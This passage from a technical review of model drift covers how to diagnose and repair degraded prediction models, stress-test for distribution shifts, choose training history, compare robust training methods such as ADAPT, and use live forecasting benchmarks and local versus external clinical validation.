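| AUROC steady, slope far from 1 | Predictions too extreme or too cautious | Rescale the log-odds, and refit if some groups remain miscalibrated |
| AUROC lower, refitted model clearly better on the same cases | Structural drift | Refit |
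| AUROC lower, refitted model no better | Harder cases, or a change too recent for the new training data | Look for better features and test again |
| Importance moved, errors steady | New mix of cases or new recording habits, harmless so far | Keep, and find the cause |
| One field changes abruptly and errors rise | Recording fault | Repair the field |
| One feature adds to the error in several windows | Lost link to the outcome | Drop the feature, refit, and test on a later window |
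| Overall results steady, one group worse | Change confined to that group | Correct the model for that group or stop using it there |
| Updated model still outside tolerance | Model no longer fit for its purpose | Withdraw |

It makes sense to try the smallest repair first. Recalibrating the intercept means estimating one number, and a few hundred recent cases may be enough for that. Refitting a large model on so few cases could make it worse. The developer needs data from a later period to test any repair.

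Before withdrawing a model, the organisation should compare it with whatever would replace it. In the first half of 2024, the children's hospital's fixed model still had an AUROC of 0.80, but its forecasts missed by an average of 10.6 beds a day. Forecasting the average from the same quarter of 2023, without a model, would have missed by about five.

### Stress tests for changes not yet in the records

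Past windows contain only the changes that have already happened. A stress test imitates a new one in old records with known outcomes, as Guttman-Kenney did by hiding missed payments. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) advises researchers to begin by listing the shifts most likely to occur in their particular task. How to alter the records depends on the type of change:

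- **New mix of cases:** give some old cases more weight and leave their features and outcomes alone.
- **Recording fault:** alter the affected field and leave the outcomes alone.
- **New policy or practice:** leave the features alone and change the outcomes that the policy would affect.

Suppose a model's error rate is 15% for patients over 75, who make up 20% of arrivals, and 8% for everyone else, giving a total error of 9.4%. If the older group's share doubled to 40%, each older patient would get a weight of 2 and each younger one a weight of 0.75, and total error would rise to 10.8%. If the highest acceptable error were 11%, the model would fail once the older group passed 43% of arrivals. Knowing how large a shift the model can tolerate is often more useful than knowing its error in one guessed scenario.

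To simulate the closure of the short-stay ward, the developer would relabel some of the spring patients who had short stays as sent home. This would reveal the extra false alarms before the ward closed. Reweighting patients could not reveal them, because the closure would not change which patients arrive.

Imitating the wrong kind of change can be worse than ignoring the change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, and then more of them will cancel. It can also fall because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros, which makes them no more likely to cancel.

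The researchers created both situations and estimated the model's F1 score without using the new outcomes. They used importance weighting, which assumes that the users have changed, and optimal transport, which assumes that only the records have changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate over 30 trials.

| Actual change | Assume no effect | Assume users changed | Assume records changed |
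|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was right. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the fault and the change in users together, which generally improved the estimates in their experiments. This requires logs from the data pipeline that record which tables failed or went stale. Telling the fault from the change in users also matters for deciding how to respond, because a change in users may call for retraining, but a model retrained on the faulty zeros would learn the fault.

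A stress test is more credible if it can reproduce a change that really occurred. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) checks this for chest X-ray classifiers, using real images from other scanners and from patients of a different recorded sex. In one set of experiments, the stress test correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for 83% of the combinations of model and shift. The shifts were between groups of images, not between years, and predicting the direction of a change correctly does not guarantee a good estimate of its size.

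### How much history to train on

A developer who refits a model must choose how far back the training data should go. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) first studied this choice with artificial data. They generated 50 periods of 5,000 cases each and trained logistic regressions to predict the last period, adding older periods to the training data one at a time.

As the training data reached further back, AUROC rose slightly and then levelled off without drift, stayed flat with covariate shift alone, and was stable at first but then declined with concept shift. The result for covariate shift may not carry over to real data, because the researchers generated the outcomes with the same kind of formula that the model fits, so what it learned from old cases was also true of new ones. A model that only approximates the real relation can perform worse when the mix of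 cases shifts towards those it fits badly.

The researchers then used records of 1.3 million students at 23 community colleges in the southern United States to predict whether students who started in 2021 would return the following year. As they extended the training data from 2020 back to 2010, AUROC hardly changed at some colleges, rose modestly at others, and rose and then fell at a third group.

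The evidence that concept shift caused those falls is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Across all the models, no measure of shift was significantly related to AUROC. A clear negative relation with concept shift appeared only after the researchers split the models into three groups by training-set size, and only in the group with the largest training sets (p = 0.003). They interpret a positive interaction between the two shifts as compounded damage, but in their regression it means that concept shift did less harm where covariate shift was greater. The artificial data had the same pattern.

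Older data can also widen performance gaps between groups. When the researchers simulated concept shift in only one group, adding older data lowered the AUROC for that group and raised it for the other, because the model moved closer to the stable group's pattern. No group did worst at every college, but larger differences in concept shift between groups defined by sex and ethnicity were associated with larger gaps in AUROC (p = 0.002). Differences in covariate shift were not (p = 0.92).

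Yao and colleagues give no rule for how far back the training data should go, but a developer can tune this. For each of several past years, the developer can train models on the previous two, four, six or more years and test them on that year, then choose the length that does best on average, both overall and for the worst-off group. The developer can then confirm the choice on a later year that wasn't used to make it.

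### Training a model to withstand drift

Some training methods are designed to make a model robust to drift in advance. Guo and colleagues compared several of them in 2022, using the Boston intensive care data. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2016 to predict death, long stays, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, then tested them on patients from 2017–2019. Domain generalisation methods favour patterns that hold in every past period, or give more weight to the period with the largest errors. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses data from new patients whose outcomes are unknown, here between 100 and 1,500, to train the network so that it represents old and new data similarly.

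Neither approach was consistently better than ordinary training on the same years. Some versions did slightly better and others slightly worse. For sepsis, where drift was greatest, the paper translates the results into errors among 100 patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis:

| Training data | Test data | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 32 | 5 |
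| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, with domain adaptation | 2017–2019 | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 23 | 4 |

Adding later training data helped more than the special method did, though it also made the training set larger. The last row is a benchmark that no hospital could have had in 2017.

The study is now a historical baseline. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, a later paper from the same group, reports better results from networks first trained on many unlabelled health records.

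ADAPT, the method that Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2026, takes a different approach. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted mixtures of these models' coefficients, and keep the mixtures that still predict well on current patients held out from training. These represent plausible futures.
3. Choose the coefficients that give the smallest loss in the worst of those futures.

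The second step excludes futures that current data make implausible, but it also restricts the method to coefficients within the range seen in past years. If a diagnosis has had a coefficient between 0.6 and 1.0 in every year so far, no mixture can give it 1.4. The researchers acknowledge that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would need other safeguards.

ADAPT was tested on mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, to predict suicide attempts within a year. The comparison methods included a model trained on all past data pooled and Maximin, which guards against the worst mixture of past years without checking whether it still fits current patients. The losses in the table are calculated with the ageing formula.

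| Method | AUROC, tested in training year | AUROC on 2020 patients, older models | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Pooled data | 0.800 | 0.846 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

ADAPT was more accurate than the pooled model from the start and lost accuracy more slowly. On 2020 patients at Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT models from Boston averaged 0.800, against 0.771 for pooled models. Maximin declined the least over eight years, but it started out less accurate. In its worst test year, a new Maximin model scored 0.721, against 0.833 for ADAPT. A slow decline alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a model, as it was with the networks tested on school portraits.

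The same caution applies to stable coefficients. The coefficients of ten influential features varied less from year to year under Maximin than under the other methods, largely because Maximin had shrunk them towards zero.

These results cover only how well the model ranks patients. The researchers kept every suicide attempt but sampled 20 other patients for each one, which changes the outcome rate. They did not report calibration. A clinic that acts at a fixed level of risk would have to recalibrate the model and then test whether its probabilities hold up as well as its AUROC does. Running ADAPT on the four intensive care tasks in Guo and colleagues' study would show whether it succeeds where the earlier methods did not.

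### Static and live forecasting tests

Organisations often choose a model from a public ranking based on fixed test data. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is an ongoing ranking in which models predict river flow, air quality, web traffic and other public series before the values exist. The first results, for June 2026, cover ten of its 17 datasets because the other seven had gaps.

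The study compared eight pretrained forecasting models and four classical methods. Chronos-2 ranked first on three established static tests, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. The table gives average ranks in the live test, where 1 is best and 12 is worst. Stability is the standard deviation of a model's error over time.

| Model | Single-value forecasts | Probability forecasts | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
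| Chronos-2 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| TiRex | 4.0 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.7 | 3.0 | 10.5 |

The models that led in static evaluation still made the best single-value forecasts, but they did badly on probability forecasts and stability. Wen and colleagues conclude that robustness to drift largely explains the reversal. Toto-1.0 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it ranked second on probability forecasts but near the bottom on stability.

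Another possible explanation is that the benchmark scaled the scores of two groups of models differently or tested them on different days, which could produce the clean split in the detailed scores. For Bitcoin prices, Chronos-2 had a smaller typical error than Moirai-2.0 (484 against 569), but its probability score was 14 times worse (0.112 against 0.008). The other two static leaders and all four classical methods also scored poorly, between 0.099 and 0.136, while the remaining pretrained models scored between 0.008 and 0.018. The benchmark scores each model only on values released after that model joins, so the test days may well have differed.

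The reversal did not last either. In four later weekly rankings of probability forecasts, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and one other model each ranked first once. One month of live results is therefore no better a basis for choosing a model than a static test. The live design is still valuable because models cannot have seen the answers, and it will eventually cover enough seasons to measure drift.

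### Recurring local validation

Hospitals face a similar choice between one broad test and continuing tests of their own. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that medicine relies too heavily on external validation, the testing of a finished model on data from elsewhere. Researchers often choose these data because they are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will be used on. Many models also use information about how a hospital works, so the paper argues that if a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, people should ask how that was possible.

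Their alternative is recurring local validation. Each hospital first tests the model on its own past records, then runs it in silent mode, recording predictions without showing them to staff. The hospital uses the silent period to adjust the model and repeats the validation at intervals after launch. Local tests can also measure things that tests on outside data cannot, such as whether staff respond to the predictions and whether the model disrupts their work.

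A hospital that adjusts its model using data from the silent period needs another period to test the adjusted version. The hospital may also have too few cases to detect a problem, especially in small groups of patients or for rare outcomes. After launch, treatment based on the predictions can distort the results.

These limits are a reason to keep external validation as well. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool that will be used outside the setting where it was developed, because it tests whether the relation between features and outcome holds across populations, health systems and measurement methods. A hospital with little data of its own can learn from the range of results elsewhere. External validation can also show that an established model performs poorly. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* cites a British test in which the Framingham heart risk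 score was badly calibrated and had no net benefit at the treatment thresholds then in use.

The same paper opposes making external validation compulsory for every new model. An immediate external test may be unnecessary if the development data are large and represent the intended patients, and the internal tests are sound. Van Calster and colleagues likewise hold that no model is ever validated once and for all, but they conclude that researchers should do more validation and monitoring.

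Youssef and colleagues make a strong case for local testing, but it does not justify replacing external tests, as their title proposes. External tests help a hospital decide whether a model is worth trying, although only recent local tests can show whether the model works for that hospital's current patients.

### Reporting guidance and regulation

Under TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, researchers should state the dates of their data, how they measured performance and whether they updated the model. Both Perth studies followed the guideline. It sets no minimum AUROC or maximum calibration error, so a study can comply fully even if its model is failing.

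Kolla and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has advocated monitoring medical devices for drift and its causes. The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates to a model, how they will be tested and their likely risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application for each one. Such a plan can include tolerances and retraining rules written before testing.
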